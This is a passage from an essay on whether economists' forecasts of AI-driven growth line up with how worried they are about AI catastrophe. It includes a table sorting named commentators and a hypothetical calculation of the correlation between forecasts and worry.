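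This kind of trust can lead people to raise their estimates of AI's speed and danger together, even if neither estimate supports the other. A reader who sees a group get AI progress right may start to believe its claims about extinction. That is sensible up to a point, but a good record on investment and test scores is fairly weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would obey anyone. Matthews calls his rule a "blunt heuristic". He also now works for the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, which funds a good deal of AI safety research, so he hears more from one side than he used to.

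People whose concern has fallen are harder to find among progress economists. In The Fulcrum's *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*, an opinion writer used to think that reducing the low probability of catastrophe was the most important task for AI regulation. The writer now worries mainly that society will miss benefits that AI can already provide. The writer called the probability low even when describing the earlier view, so the writer's priorities may have changed while the estimate of risk stayed the same. Faster progress could also cause this change, since people miss out on more by going without AI as it improves.

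### Who ends up where

| | Less worried about catastrophe | More worried | Beliefs about AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt explosive growth | Cowen; the author of Faster, Please! | Smith; Jones; Fukuyama; Matthews | Cowen, Smith and the newsletter's author expect very rapid gains, and Matthews is open to them. Jones expects people to keep some essential tasks for decades. |
| Expect explosive growth, or treat it as a serious prospect | Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett | Amodei; Clark | All five think AI could do most or all of the work people do now. |

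Matthews and Fukuyama are in the worried column because they became more worried, but they may be less worried than Smith.

All four cells contain people, so a person's growth forecast doesn't settle how worried they are. Beliefs about AI's capability distinguish the groups even less well, since every cell includes people who expect extremely capable AI. Smith's case is more informative than the others because he has described his views both before and after they changed. He grew more worried as his opinion of AI's abilities rose, which partly supports the speed explanation, but his growth forecast stayed modest and he still likes technology. His views changed most on who would control a powerful AI and what they would ask it to do.

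These cases don't show how common each combination of growth forecast and concern about catastrophe is. Imagine 1,000 progress writers, of whom 400 expect slow growth and are calm, 400 expect fast growth and are worried, and 100 fall into each of the other two combinations. Growth forecasts and concern would have a strong correlation of 0.6, even though 200 writers would be exceptions.

People who publicly change their minds are an especially unrepresentative sample. Shapira invited Smith back because prominent people so rarely revise their estimates by that much, and the show aims to make people more alarmed about AI. People who have stopped worrying have less reason to say so publicly and fewer shows on which to do it. Four of the people in the table also work at Anthropic or for a foundation that funds AI safety, and three more own a company that sells automation. To measure how often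 growth forecasts and concern go together, a researcher would have to choose whom to include before learning their views.
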